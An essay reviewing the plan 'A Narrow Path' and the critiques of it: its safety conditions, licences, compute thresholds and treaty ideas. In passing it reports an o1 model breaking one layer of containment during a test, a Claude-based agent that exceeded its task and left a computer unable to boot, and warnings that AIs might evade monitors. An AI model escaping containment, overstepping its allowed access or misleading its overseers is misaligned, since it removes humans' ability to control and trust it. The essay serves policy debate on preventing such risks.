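# Reception and critiques of ControlAI's A Narrow Path

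## What A Narrow Path proposes and who responded

*A Narrow Path* is a roughly 80-page policy plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans across general tasks. ControlAI, a London non-profit that campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, published the plan on 2 October 2024. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, is the lead author.

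The few direct responses to A Narrow Path are one long newsletter review, a few forum threads, a short notice from a research institute, two podcasts, a webinar, an article by the webinar's chair, and a red-teaming event in which participants looked for ways the plan could fail. Most people who responded already thought superintelligence was dangerous. They argued mainly about whether regulators could define and enforce the rules, what the rules would cost, and whether states would join and comply.

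### The premise and the three phases

In *A Narrow Path*, the summary of their plan posted on the forum LessWrong, Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) assume that AI could cause human extinction and ask what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years. They also require the response to leave a stable world in which states coordinate, so that no single state imposes the solution on the rest.

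Miotti gave his reasons for the premise in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Gus Docker. He said companies are spending tens of billions of dollars to build superintelligence but cannot predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. They know roughly that more computing power yields a stronger model, but not at what point it will code or persuade as well as a person. The usual training method, which rewards answers that people like, doesn't reveal what goes on inside the system either. Miotti expects extinction by default if a company succeeds under these conditions. The plan puts superintelligence 3 to 15 years away. Miotti called this range rough and not very important, since governments would struggle to act in time at either end.

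Phase 0, called Safety, is the 20-year prohibition. Miotti described the fixed term as a "forcing function" because it let the authors check whether they would expect their full list of measures to prevent superintelligence for that long. The term also allows for how slowly governments build institutions. Other AI development would continue, and Miotti still expects it to transform work and education.

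Phase 1, Stability, deals with the pressure on each country to defect once others do. ControlAI proposes an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. The agency would track stocks of computing power and check that each member enforces the safety conditions, and members would also monitor one another. The plan's main reward for joining is GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. This joint laboratory would do research too risky for private companies, under the kind of security used for state secrets, and would share results with member states once it had shown them to be safe. Miotti told Docker that some results might go only to member governments, because even a controllable AI for chemistry could help someone make a pathogen.

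Phase 2 of *A Narrow Path*, called Flourishing, aims for "transformative AI under human control". The paper calls for a science of intelligence and a way to measure it (a metrology) before anyone builds such AI. Miotti compares intelligence to temperature, which people felt long before they could measure it. With a working measure, a regulator could find the level at which AI becomes dangerous and set the legal limit some way below it, as engineers do with the load on a bridge. Developers could also specify in advance what a system must never do and, for core components at least, prove mathematically that it will not.

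### The four safety conditions

Phase 0 rests on four conditions:

1. AIs may not improve other AIs.
2. An AI must be unable to break out of the environment it runs in.
3. Developers may not build unbounded AIs, whose abilities nobody can predict and limit beforehand.
4. General intelligence has a ceiling, so that no system reaches a superhuman level at general tasks.

The fourth is the prohibition itself. The first two support it, because a system that can rewrite itself or escape its environment can also get past any limit a regulator has set. The third is included because nobody can enforce a limit on a system whose abilities they cannot predict.

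The first condition forbids "found systems" from improving other found systems. ControlAI coined the term for AIs produced by mathematical optimization, as opposed to code that people write, so that the condition would not ban ordinary programming. ChatGPT is a found system because engineers set up a training process that adjusted the model's internal numbers until its answers scored well.

Miotti went through some cases with Docker. A Narrow Path clearly aims to prevent GPT-4 from giving considerable help in the development of GPT-5. Handwritten code that optimizes other handwritten code stays legal, and so does an AI that transcribes a meeting of AI developers. The policy does not cover Nvidia's use of AI to design chips. An OpenAI researcher who asks a language model for code falls in between, and Miotti would leave such cases to company protocols and, ultimately, the courts.

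On the second condition, Miotti cited an incident that OpenAI had reported weeks earlier, in September 2024. During testing, its o1 model was given a broken hacking exercise that could not be solved as set. By Miotti's account, the model gained control of the virtual machine around the exercise, started a new environment there and used it to solve the task. It got through one layer of containment but did not leave the server. Under the plan, a developer would have to show that its model cannot do this, or remove the ability, or give up the model.

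An unbounded AI is one whose capabilities and behaviour nobody can reliably predict and limit in advance. A network that learns only from cancer scans is bounded. So is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, because its developers can say with confidence that it will not hack a bank. Docker suggested that "unbounded" therefore just meant "general", but Miotti disagreed, saying that a developer could bound a general model for a particular danger, for instance by guaranteeing that it had no chemistry in its training data and could not have learned the subject another way. The plan lets the developer choose the method but requires a safety justification, or safety case, before deployment. This is an argument that the system will not use the capabilities that worry the regulator.

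No measure of general intelligence exists yet, so ControlAI bases its limit on compute, the amount of computing power used in training. Miotti conceded that this is only a proxy, since better algorithms get more out of the same compute and models such as o1 gain ability by computing longer over each answer. The plan therefore adds a second test, comparing AIs with human remote workers on the same tasks. A system that outperforms the workers counts as crossing the compute threshold, however little compute went into it.

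### Regulators, licences and a treaty

National regulators would enforce all this, and a treaty would make the commitments binding between countries. ControlAI later condensed the national part into a short brief for lawmakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which proposes turning the existing AI safety institutes, so far advisory bodies, into independent regulators. The brief sets out Phase 0's three licences and their thresholds as follows. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

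| Licence | Who needs it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train | Present a plan for reducing risks, including shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second | Track hardware and verify who the customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Show that changes keep the model within the rules; approval is automatic if its capabilities do not grow significantly |

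A data centre running at a full 10^17 operations a second would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to perform 10^25 operations, so one small enough to escape the compute licence could not, on its own, quickly train a model that requires a licence. Miotti used the same reasoning for another measure in the plan, a cap on the total computing power of any one data centre. With such a cap, inspectors could calculate a "breakout time", as with nuclear material. This is the time a cheater would need to reach a forbidden result, and therefore the time inspectors would have to react.

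The four conditions apply below the thresholds too. A model that helps build other models would be illegal whatever its size. In an emergency, the authorities could call on a model's developer or computing provider to shut it down, and the brief would give a new AI Safety Board the power to order a shutdown.

Miotti also hopes for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are chip features that let others monitor or restrict the chip's use. Such a chip could check that a training run has a valid licence. The mechanisms were still prototypes in 2024, and Miotti did not want governments to wait for them, since inspectors could start by making visits and checking the size and power consumption of data centres.

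### The response from October 2024 to June 2025

On the day ControlAI announced the plan on Twitter, a reader linked to it on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked what people there thought. That post has a score of 68 and no comments on a mirror of the forum. In early October, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the only long review of the plan in *AI #84*, an issue of a newsletter on AI. The LessWrong post followed on 7 October and reached a score of 81. It received about ten comments, including two replies from ControlAI and some of the most specific objections anyone has made to the text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, wrote three sentences about the plan in its *October 2024 Newsletter*.

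Two podcasts then interviewed Andrea Miotti about the plan. David Wood and Calum Chace hosted London Futurists' 41-minute episode, *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti* (2024), released on 21 October. The episode notes mention "lots of feedback, both positive and negative", but don't describe any of it. The Future of Life Institute released its interview on 25 October. At nearly an hour and a half, it is the fullest spoken account of the plan. Docker, the host, pressed Miotti on several points, including authoritarian control, secret training runs spread over many sites, and what a country like Nigeria would gain by signing. But Miotti was explaining his own proposal to a mostly sympathetic host, so the interview is better evidence of what the plan means than of how outsiders judged it.

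On 9 November Wood chaired a webinar with Miotti and four other panellists. It also covered *The Compendium*, and one of its authors was on the panel. The discussion left little time for audience questions, so Wood later posted them online with some draft answers. Several of the questions, such as how an AI would regard living beings or what a North Korean AI would believe, are about AI in general and have little to do with the plan's text.

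*Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (David Wood, 2024), written a week later, compares four courses: urging every developer to be careful, restricting the work to a single organisation, banning the specific steps that could lead to superintelligence, and pausing all improvement of AI. Wood prefers the third and offers Phase 0 as an example of what the ban could contain, calling it "as good a starting point as any other". Wood also doubts that any list of forbidden steps can be complete, because new abilities sometimes emerge from systems that looked simple, and so wants governments to start work on the science of intelligence urgently instead of leaving it to Phase 2. Wood was involved in the podcast, the webinar and the article, so there are fewer respondents than the number of items suggests.

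The last event was in June 2025, when Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, held a sprint to red-team the plan. Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* is one of the entries.

### What ControlAI did with the plan

ControlAI also took its proposals to politicians. Its campaign plan, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, names *A Narrow Path* as the first piece of groundwork. The campaign has two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence, and the second is to brief everyone involved in the democratic process and ask them to take a public position. ControlAI wrote policy briefs for individual countries and draft bills for the UK and the US. Its volunteer guide, *How to Help*, offers the briefs for use with officials and refers readers to *A Narrow Path* for more detail.

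The briefs keep the four conditions and the three licences but leave out the 20-year term, GUARD and the international agency. They also differ by country. The general version would let the regulator delete a developer's AI systems and pursue the developer criminally. ControlAI's UK version leaves this out and would place the regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

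By ControlAI's count, more than 20 UK parliamentarians from several parties publicly backed the campaign in under three months, over a third of those it had briefed. Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI*, an online reference page last updated in February 2026, gives a figure of more than 100, in a summary written by a language model. ControlAI says that by supporting its campaign statement, these politicians recognised a risk of extinction from AI and called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A member of parliament can agree to that without having read *A Narrow Path* or accepting a 20-year prohibition or a ban on AIs that improve other AIs. The campaign also describes its target as AI "more intelligent than all of humanity combined", whereas the fourth condition would stop development much earlier, at superhuman performance on general tasks.

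## Praise for a concrete plan, and calls to change its aim

The strongest case for the plan, made by Mowshowitz in October 2024, depends very little on the individual rules. ControlAI had asked where the world needs to end up and what it would take to get there. Mowshowitz thought these were the right questions, and more useful than asking what is achievable now.

### The argument in *AI #84*

Mowshowitz believes that nobody is close to knowing how to handle a superintelligence, so building one now would probably be "collective suicide". Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can, would on its own cause smaller problems, though some would be serious. If those were the only problems, Mowshowitz thinks people would have to go ahead and build it. But Mowshowitz expects that once AGI exists, the world will rapidly build superintelligence, "one way or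 another". Mowshowitz therefore argues that a plan has to prevent that step, and that the way to write one is to imagine a future in which nobody has built superintelligence and work backwards to the measures that would produce it. Those measures may be very unpleasant, in which case readers have to decide whether they would be worse than a plan that fails.

Mowshowitz asked people to read ControlAI's plan as a claim rather than a call to implement it. The claim is that its measures are plausibly sufficient, and that nobody has a less onerous plan that is also plausibly sufficient. A critic can answer by finding a flaw in the measures, by producing a less onerous plan that would also work, or by rejecting the premise that superintelligence is coming and would be dangerous. Someone who rejects the premise can stop there, or can suppose for the sake of argument that society has decided against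 superintelligence and debate how best to prevent it. Mowshowitz predicted that many readers would instead skim the document, see a licence or a restriction, call it a "war on math" or a bid for global government, and move on.

This is a good standard for criticism, but it's a weak endorsement. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could easily define or enforce the four safety conditions, suspected that some details were poorly laid out, and admitted not examining the objections to them in depth. Mowshowitz therefore used "plausibly sufficient" to describe ControlAI's claim, without going through the measures and concluding that they would work.

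Mowshowitz also thought it would be "overdeterminedly premature" to write the agenda into law, meaning that any one of several reasons was enough to make it too early. The text was far from a model bill and needed a lot of debate. For now, Mowshowitz wanted people to gather information and ask which decisions would make such a plan impossible later. The review said that everyone involved understood it was too early to legislate. That seems wrong about ControlAI. The summary in *A Narrow Path* describes Phase 0 as laws and policies that countries should implement immediately, and ControlAI went on to draft bills for two countries.

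### Fine, or almost all costs

The review then asks each reader to choose one of three positions:

1. A superintelligence built under current conditions will turn out fine.
2. Nobody will build one under anything like current conditions.
3. We must prevent anyone from building one soon, at almost all costs.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the review called this an invalid trilemma, because there is a large gap between "fine" and worth preventing at "almost all costs". The commenter guessed that by "fine" Mowshowitz meant something like "we don't all die".

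That reading closes only some of the gap, since a future in which most people lose their jobs but survive would now count as fine. Someone who thinks companies will build superintelligence soon and puts the chance of extinction at 2% can't say that it will turn out fine, but might still reject a 20-year prohibition and prefer mandatory testing. To move this person to "almost all costs", Mowshowitz would also need to argue how much is worth giving up to avoid a 2% chance of extinction, and what harm the prohibition itself might do. Mowshowitz allows for people who think it's too early to tell whether either of the first two positions is true, and advises them to keep their options open. But the person with the 2% estimate may be quite sure of it.

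The three options work better as a request for candour. Many opponents of AI regulation hold one of the first two positions, and arguing about licensing thresholds wastes time if the real disagreement is over whether superintelligence is possible. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz made the same request about a different plan, telling people who don't expect superintelligence soon to reject anything like it and to "say so plainly".

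### Whether anyone has a less onerous plan

That different plan bears on the other half of Mowshowitz's claim, that nobody had a less onerous alternative. It is called Plan A, and it is the course recommended in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, AI Futures Project, published in July 2026. Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. Companies would keep training stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds. Those AIs would then work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend, while guards and other AIs watched them.

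Plan A would be much less onerous for companies and the public than ControlAI's proposal. It allows general AI that would outperform ordinary remote workers, which Phase 0 would prohibit, and it uses AIs to make later AIs safe, which would probably fall under ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs. But it would place heavy demands on governments. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, which they would have to move to sites that a rival can inspect.

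It is harder to say whether Plan A is also sufficient. Its safety depends on holding genius-level AIs in data centres they cannot escape from, a risk ControlAI's plan avoids by never letting anyone build them. The AI Futures Project also sketched a stricter alternative, Plan S, and told a critic that Plan S might be better than Plan A. So Mowshowitz's claim may well have been correct in October 2024, but ControlAI can't just repeat it now. Alexander offers Plan A as a minimum standard, in much the same spirit as Mowshowitz's review. He thinks voters should ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to an outcome as good, and demand better if it wouldn't.

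### A date or a condition

Several people who shared ControlAI's aim wanted to change when the prohibition would end. MIRI was sceptical of a fixed-term moratorium and preferred a halt "until humanity is truly ready to proceed", though it appreciated that ControlAI had chosen a period of decades rather than months.

The disagreement would matter most if nobody had learned to control superintelligence after 20 years. A law with an end date would lapse unless legislators renewed it, whereas a conditional halt would continue until someone showed that the condition had been met. ControlAI's wording narrows the difference somewhat, since *A Narrow Path* asks for "at least 20 years" and Miotti uses the number to test the measures. On that reading, 20 years is more a period the measures should be able to last than a date when they end. A conditional halt also requires somebody to judge when the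 condition has been met, and MIRI's short notice doesn't include a test of readiness or specify who would apply it.

Wood would also end the ban on a condition rather than a date, keeping it until it is "absolutely clear" how to make superintelligence safe, but doesn't mention that ControlAI's ban lasts a set number of years. Wood's more important change is to state in the agreement from the start that countries may change course. They would pause all improvements in AI if the science of intelligence goes badly, and let one global organisation develop superintelligence if it goes well.

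Wood wouldn't begin with the broader pause because it would be harder to win support for. Countries would join partly for the benefits of safer AI, such as clean energy and better medicine, and a freeze on every improvement would make those benefits seem unlikely. (One entry in Apart Research's sprint did call for a moratorium on all general AI systems.) Wood also considers the argument for going straight to a single organisation. More groups will be able to build superintelligence as hardware and software improve, so perhaps a carefully chosen team should build it first. Wood answers that such a team could lose control of what it built, even without competitors. Wood adds that a ban might last longer than people expect, because narrow AI could help inspectors and fewer people would want to build superintelligence once they understood the danger.

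Alexander's account of Plan A, by contrast, gives a reason against a longer halt, since a delay of several decades gives the agreement time to collapse. The main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project also assumes that a country might cheat with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never find, and calculates that it would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If these estimates are right, a 20-year prohibition is already risky, and waiting for readiness could be riskier still. MIRI's objection is strongest if governments can maintain a halt for as long as they like, but nobody who responded to the plan showed that they can.

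An audience member at Wood's November 2024 webinar wanted to change the order of the phases instead. The plan puts Safety (Phase 0) before Stability (Phase 1), but the questioner thought governments had to tackle the concentration of power at the same time as the loss of control. Otherwise, one or two states or people might be ruling the world by the time Phase 0 was complete. In the questions and answers Wood posted afterwards, Robert Whitfield, a panelist who chairs the One World Trust's trustees, partly agreed. He said work on Phase 1 could start early, but the pause should still come first.

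### What the delay is for

One LessWrong commenter found the executive summary "essentially right" and objected only that the plan lacked a further phase for human intelligence augmentation (using biology or technology to make people smarter). The commenter gave no reasons, but readers of *AI 2040* later debated the same idea in some detail. One of them asked Kokotajlo why Plan S had no such programme. The reader thought that humanity might be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and that the purpose of the extra time is to make people smarter.

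In the AI Futures Project discussion, Kokotajlo replied that enhanced people might just race to superintelligence faster, and that there are other ways to prepare, such as improving public understanding or making developers prove that their systems are safe. He also said that raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, as the reader had in mind, would be almost impossible within 30 years. This last point is a problem for anyone who wants to add augmentation to a 20-year plan. A smaller group of enhanced scientists might be possible sooner, but even children whose genes were edited in the first year would be only about 19 when the plan ended.

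*A Path to Human Autonomy* proposes a more radical use of the delay. Its author had submitted an early version to an essay contest the day before ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, and later listed ControlAI's plan among related proposals. The essay accepts that delay is necessary but argues that it "isn't itself a solution" and won't last more than a handful of years. It says people should use that time to prepare to create digital people, conscious minds that run on computers and share human values. Some could be copies of scanned human brains. Digital people could improve themselves as quickly as an AI can, so a rogue AI would have to catch up with them.

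The essay predicts the first complete scan of a human brain, down to the connections between neurons, by the mid-2030s, and a working copy perhaps a couple of years later. That would fit within ControlAI's 20 years. But the author also warns that such minds could copy and modify themselves until they had very little humanity left and were about as dangerous as the AI they were supposed to guard against. It's hard to see this as a safer final phase than the one ControlAI proposed.

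### The evidence in the introduction

A LessWrong commenter who sympathised with many of the plan's claims gave the most detailed criticism of how ControlAI argues. The commenter checked four factual claims in the introduction for supporting evidence or reasoning, and judged that two of the four had neither.

One failure was the statement that recent history has shown "we can create artificial intelligence (AI) that can rival humanity". ControlAI supported this with Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, a March 2023 article whose author gave the chatbot an IQ of 155. The test included general knowledge questions, such as the capital of Ukraine, and abstract reasoning questions, such as what Harry Potter and Bugs Bunny have in common. The commenter called this an odd way to measure the most capable AI, and pointed out that a high score on such a test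 doesn't show that AI can rival humanity. The other failure was the claim that "reasonable estimates" put the cost of superintelligence at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, for which ControlAI gave no source. The commenter knew of a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that companies might be willing to spend about $100 billion on AGI, but the amount companies are willing to spend isn't the same as the cost.

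The commenter accepted the claim that leaders, scientists and AI companies have acknowledged catastrophic risks. ControlAI's sources included statements by Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen and an open letter that many leading scientists signed. But the commenter noted that many other leaders had not acknowledged these risks, and that a report commissioned by the US State Department doesn't commit the US government to its findings.

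A second reader disputed the other claim that had passed. ControlAI had written that companies publicly treat superintelligence as a matter of "when" and not "if", citing an essay by Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, and an OpenAI announcement of research grants. The second reader pointed out that Balwit's byline says the essay is personal and doesn't represent Anthropic. Both texts are also full of phrases like "I expect" and "could arrive", so the reader thought the claim was untrue. If that's right, only one of the four claims has adequate support. The second reader did defend ControlAI against the first commenter's suggestion that much of the text was there to persuade people or to signal loyalty to a group, replying that a writer who leaves out a reference may still be trying to describe the world.

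The first commenter conceded that both failed claims might be true, and that the first probably was. The commenter also said that having about half the claims hold up was normal for advocacy, though below the usual standard on LessWrong, and that the plan did better than *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series on the race to superintelligence. The commenter acknowledged not having checked the three phases, which contain the actual policies. The errors therefore don't show that the four conditions or the licences would fail. They do matter for readers who aren't yet worried about superintelligence, because the plan assumes the risk of extinction and those readers would look to the introduction for reasons to believe in it.

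A reader of Mowshowitz's review also complained about the plan's length, asking why people who worry about existential risk write such long documents when cutting the weakest parts of an argument usually improves the rest. The obvious defence is that a plan can't be shown to be sufficient without explaining how its parts work. But 80 pages also put people off reading. Mowshowitz expected most readers to skim the plan or give it to a language model, and the commenter who checked the sources had only skimmed it beyond the introduction.

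## Whether the rules can be defined and enforced, and at what cost

Mowshowitz had a doubt about each of the four safety conditions. Most of these doubts are questions about particular cases, so readers can check them against what ControlAI wrote. *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, an entry in Apart Research's sprint, also found some of the definitions vague.

### AIs that improve AIs

A Narrow Path's first condition is meant to stop AIs from improving themselves or each other "at machine speed". Mowshowitz called the ban "a tough ask even if you want it", because in 2024 AI was already helping to build AI in a less dramatic way. Software engineers get much more done with Claude or o1, and some of them build AI. It is unclear how a regulator should treat an engineer who uses a coding assistant or pastes in code from a chatbot. Mowshowitz also asked when more of this becomes something different,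 and whether anyone could stop it.

One LessWrong commenter wanted to drop the condition altogether. They thought it covered few threats that the rest of the plan didn't already address, or covered them ineffectively. They also thought it would be too unpopular to implement, and that a version mild enough to pass would be too weak to be useful. They preferred a plan with a lower safety tax, meaning less money, usefulness or speed lost to safety rules. It would keep the other three conditions and rely more on reacting to problems as they appear.

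ControlAI asked whether the commenter still found the condition too onerous after reading the policy that enforces it. It wrote that the policy covers only found systems, and therefore applies to a very small part of all AI activity and leaves most harmless software alone. The commenter replied that "found system" seems to include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI, which would make the rule "still fairly onerous", and ControlAI did not respond.

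The rejoinder is right about the definition, but that alone doesn't make the rule onerous. The condition forbids using one found system to improve another. Someone who asks ChatGPT to plan a holiday or write a payroll program doesn't break it, so how onerous the rule is depends on how much people use AI to make other AIs. ControlAI's reply doesn't settle that question either. A hospital statistician who asks ChatGPT for help training a small network to read scans is using one found system to develop another, even though the result is the kind of narrow AI ControlAI wants to keep.

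Nobody in the thread returned to the objection that the ban on AIs improving AIs covers few extra threats. If the other three conditions held perfectly, an AI could improve another AI only up to the legal ceiling, and the ban would add little. The argument for the ban is that the other conditions won't hold perfectly. A regulator that tests a model needs some assurance that the model won't rewrite itself soon afterward.

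### A programmer with a chatbot

If a programmer asks a chatbot to write the code that will train a new language model, both the chatbot and the new model are clearly found systems under ControlAI's definition. The definition also makes clear that the programmer could legally write the same code by hand.

A Narrow Path doesn't settle what counts as an AI improving another AI. A chatbot helping a programmer build a new model might correct a misplaced bracket, explain a textbook method that the programmer then implements, or suggest a change that halves the training time. All three help to produce the new model, and the programmer may not know in advance which kind of help it will give.

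One way to draw the line is by speed. Wood's summary of Phase 0 uses the phrase "at machine speed", which would allow a programmer to read and paste each of an AI's suggestions but would forbid an AI agent to write the code, run experiments all night and keep whatever works. But Miotti's example in the Future of Life Institute interview, GPT-4 giving considerable help with GPT-5, depends on the amount of help, not its speed. ControlAI's later brief for lawmakers omits "at machine speed" and forbids AIs to upgrade or build other AIs, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The word "particularly" makes this broader than the rule ControlAI had defended on LessWrong, which covered only found systems.

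The brief also calls the four prohibitions both "behaviours" and "capabilities". A ban on the behaviour would make only the programmer's use of the chatbot an offence, while a ban on the capability would make the chatbot itself illegal, because a model that writes good software can also write training code.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* offers a narrower definition of recursive self-improvement, as a loop in which an AI makes itself meaningfully more capable and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. A ban on such loops would leave the programmer's chatbot legal, but an inspector might not recognise a loop until the second round of improvement.

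The Institute for Security and Technology adds that AI systems at leading companies increasingly automate parts of their own development. Mowshowitz's hard cases involved a person who did the work with some help from AI. A system that does part of the work alone is much more clearly an AI improving AIs. If the trend continues, the definition will become easier to apply to the most important cases, and companies will have to give up much more to comply with it.

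### Breaking out of a poorly protected environment

Mowshowitz objected to the second condition, arguing that whether an AI can break out depends on its environment. He said that the AIs of 2024 were already on the verge of breaking out of a sufficiently unprotected one, and that many people would set them free on purpose.

An anecdote in the same newsletter shows that it can be unclear whether an AI has broken out. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent built on Claude to connect to another computer on his home network, then walked away. The agent found the computer, logged in and began upgrading the system software. It also edited the startup settings, after which the computer no longer started. The agent went far beyond its task, but it's hard to say that it escaped, because Shlegeris had let it run commands and had asked it to log in.

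ControlAI's brief would forbid an AI to access external systems "even with authorisation" if the regulator considers the extent of the access unsafe. An owner therefore couldn't make a breakout legal by permitting it, which answers the point about people who set AIs free, at least on paper. But the regulator would then have to judge a model together with where it runs, since the same model could be safe in a sealed laboratory and unsafe on someone's laptop.

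The definition of "breaking out" also affects how the rule treats staff mistakes. Suppose a developer accidentally leaves a test machine connected to the internet and the model uses the connection. If "breaking out" means overcoming containment, the model may not have broken any rule, because there was no barrier to overcome. The brief's wording also covers access to external systems, so the developer could be breaking the law through a configuration error. A strict regulator might even conclude that no model good at hacking can satisfy the condition anywhere.

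### What could show that an AI is bounded

Mowshowitz asked which AIs anyone can be confident will stay bounded once they have tools and interact with the world. ControlAI's answer is the safety justification, and Mowshowitz said of this only that it would be tough.

A model's abilities are hard to bound if it can use tools, because the tools can give it what the developer left out. Miotti had suggested that a developer could bound a general model by making sure it never learned any chemistry. That might work for a model that only answers questions from memory, but a model that can search the web can look up the chemistry, and one that can run programs can download specialist software. The developer's argument would have to cover every tool the model might reach, including tools that don't exist yet.

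The brief eases the requirement, because a safety case only has to argue that the AI won't use a dangerous ability. A model could then have such an ability and still count as bounded. Much of the evidence would come from tests, and Wood warns that new AIs might evade or mislead whoever monitors them.

*A Narrow Path* says in its introduction that nobody can currently predict how intelligent advanced AIs will be. Taken literally, this means no advanced general model could satisfy the third condition today. ControlAI may be content with that result, but the condition would then effectively ban new general models until a science of intelligence exists, which is a much larger demand than paperwork before deployment.

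### How to measure general intelligence

Mowshowitz's only comment on the fourth condition was that someone would have to define, measure and enforce it. ControlAI's comparison with human remote workers is a reasonable way to start measuring it, but the result depends heavily on which tasks the comparison includes and how the regulator scores them.

A medical study that Mowshowitz discussed in the same newsletter shows how much the scoring can matter. GPT-4 did far better than doctors on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, but it named the correct diagnosis in 66% of cases, compared with 62% for the doctors. A regulator could therefore rate the AI well above human level or only slightly above it, depending on the measure used. A company could argue for whichever tasks and scoring kept its model under the limit.

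The test also comes late, because inspectors can give tasks only to a model that already exists. Before training, they can rely only on the compute threshold.

### Better algorithms and smaller data centres

The objection that could most damage the plan concerns that threshold. One writer makes it in two essays, and on LessWrong called it the plan's primary weakness. *Proactive If-Then Safety Cases* argues that ControlAI assumes dangerous AI needs large data centres. ControlAI acknowledged that a large automated search might find much better algorithms, and the first condition would forbid such a search. But the essay argues that the plan fails if people with limited computing power and a little help from AI have a smaller but still considerable chance of finding those algorithms.

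*A Path to Human Autonomy* adds that a pause in large training runs could make matters worse. AI companies that can't build bigger models would use their engineers and computers for research instead. When the pause ended, the next large run might use algorithms that made the model thousands or millions of times more capable. Regulators would therefore have to stop the research as well. The essay calls that infeasible, because research doesn't need large blocks of computing power and a ban would have to cover every unmonitored personal computer in the world.

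The essay refers to a roughly thousandfold improvement over seven years in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that happened again, a model that now takes 10^25 operations to train would take 10^22. The largest data centre exempt from ControlAI's compute licence could then finish in about 28 hours a training run that now takes it a little over three years, so inspectors who had counted on having years to notice a violation would have about a day.

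*Keep the Future Human*, an essay with an aim similar to ControlAI's, proposes an international agency that could lower the computation limit to compensate for better algorithms. This would work for a while, but to restore the three-year margin after a thousandfold improvement, governments would have to license anything above 10^14 operations per second, roughly one high-end gaming graphics card. ControlAI's remote-worker test would still outlaw a dangerous model however little compute it used, but it wouldn't help anyone find the model. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) identifies decentralised computing as another challenge to rules based on compute, since developers could spread their work over many small sites.

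Other proposals regulate the research itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests rules for whole companies, which might apply once a company's annual spending on AI research or computing passes a threshold. Regulators could then examine how the company handles a new algorithmic secret before using it in training. This would miss the small groups that are a concern in the two essays. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes a treaty that restricts research as well as large training runs, and admits that it's hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. *Article IX* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website is much more intrusive than counting chips, since it would station auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from forbidden research, and inside some former AI research organisations.

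Neither essay shows that such large advances are likely. *A Path to Human Autonomy* calls a millionfold improvement within five years a "worst likely case", and predicts it only if AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own progress. The first condition, which the LessWrong commenter wanted to drop, is aimed at that feedback loop. This is a reason to keep the condition, though people could still look for better algorithms themselves.

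*Proactive If-Then Safety Cases* suggests testing how quickly researchers can improve algorithms without new hardware, but warns that a realistic test would produce the advances people worry about and that companies would be tempted to use them.

### The shutdown switch and GUARD's income

A LessWrong commenter argued that the developer or computing provider responsible for an emergency shutdown might be slow to act because the shutdown would be costly and painful for it. The commenter proposed giving the regulator the shutdown switch and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. In a later edit, the commenter guessed that ControlAI already intended something like this through hardware-enabled mechanisms, and that shutdown by companies was a stopgap.

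The AI Safety Board in ControlAI's later brief settles who gives the order, but a company still has to carry it out unless the chips let the regulator do so directly. The commenter's arrangement would be faster, but the risk of a large bill for a false alarm would give the regulator a reason to hesitate. The switch would also be an obvious target for hackers.

Another commenter thought the industry might accept the plan more readily if GUARD, the joint international laboratory, could raise money by selling stock and subscriptions to its models. They expected this to make GUARD more productive and shorten the dangerous period of the arms race. Selling subscriptions to systems GUARD had already shown to be safe would fit the plan fairly well. Selling stock would fit less well, because shareholders would want faster releases, and ControlAI wants to keep this research out of private companies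 partly to avoid that pressure.

### The safety tax

None of the people who objected to the plan's cost gave a figure for it, and neither did ControlAI in its reply on LessWrong. The available figures cover only parts of the cost, and none comes from a study of the plan.

A little evidence comes from Anthropic's attempt in 2026 to limit how much its Fable 5 model would help with some kinds of AI development. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quoted the company's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This makes ControlAI's claim about a "very small subset" of AI activity more believable, although the first condition would cover more than Anthropic's limits did. But Anthropic withdrew the policy after a widespread outcry, which supports the LessWrong commenter's prediction that such a rule would be too unpopular.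 Secrecy may have contributed to the outcry, though. Willison objected specifically that the model would give worse answers without telling the user, so an open ban might have met less anger.

A rule that affects only a small share of traffic can still take away something valuable from the people who rely on it. *A Path to Human Autonomy* cites estimates that coding assistants were speeding up work by 5% to 20%, and predicts that the gain will keep growing. AI developers who obeyed the first condition would lose much of that gain.

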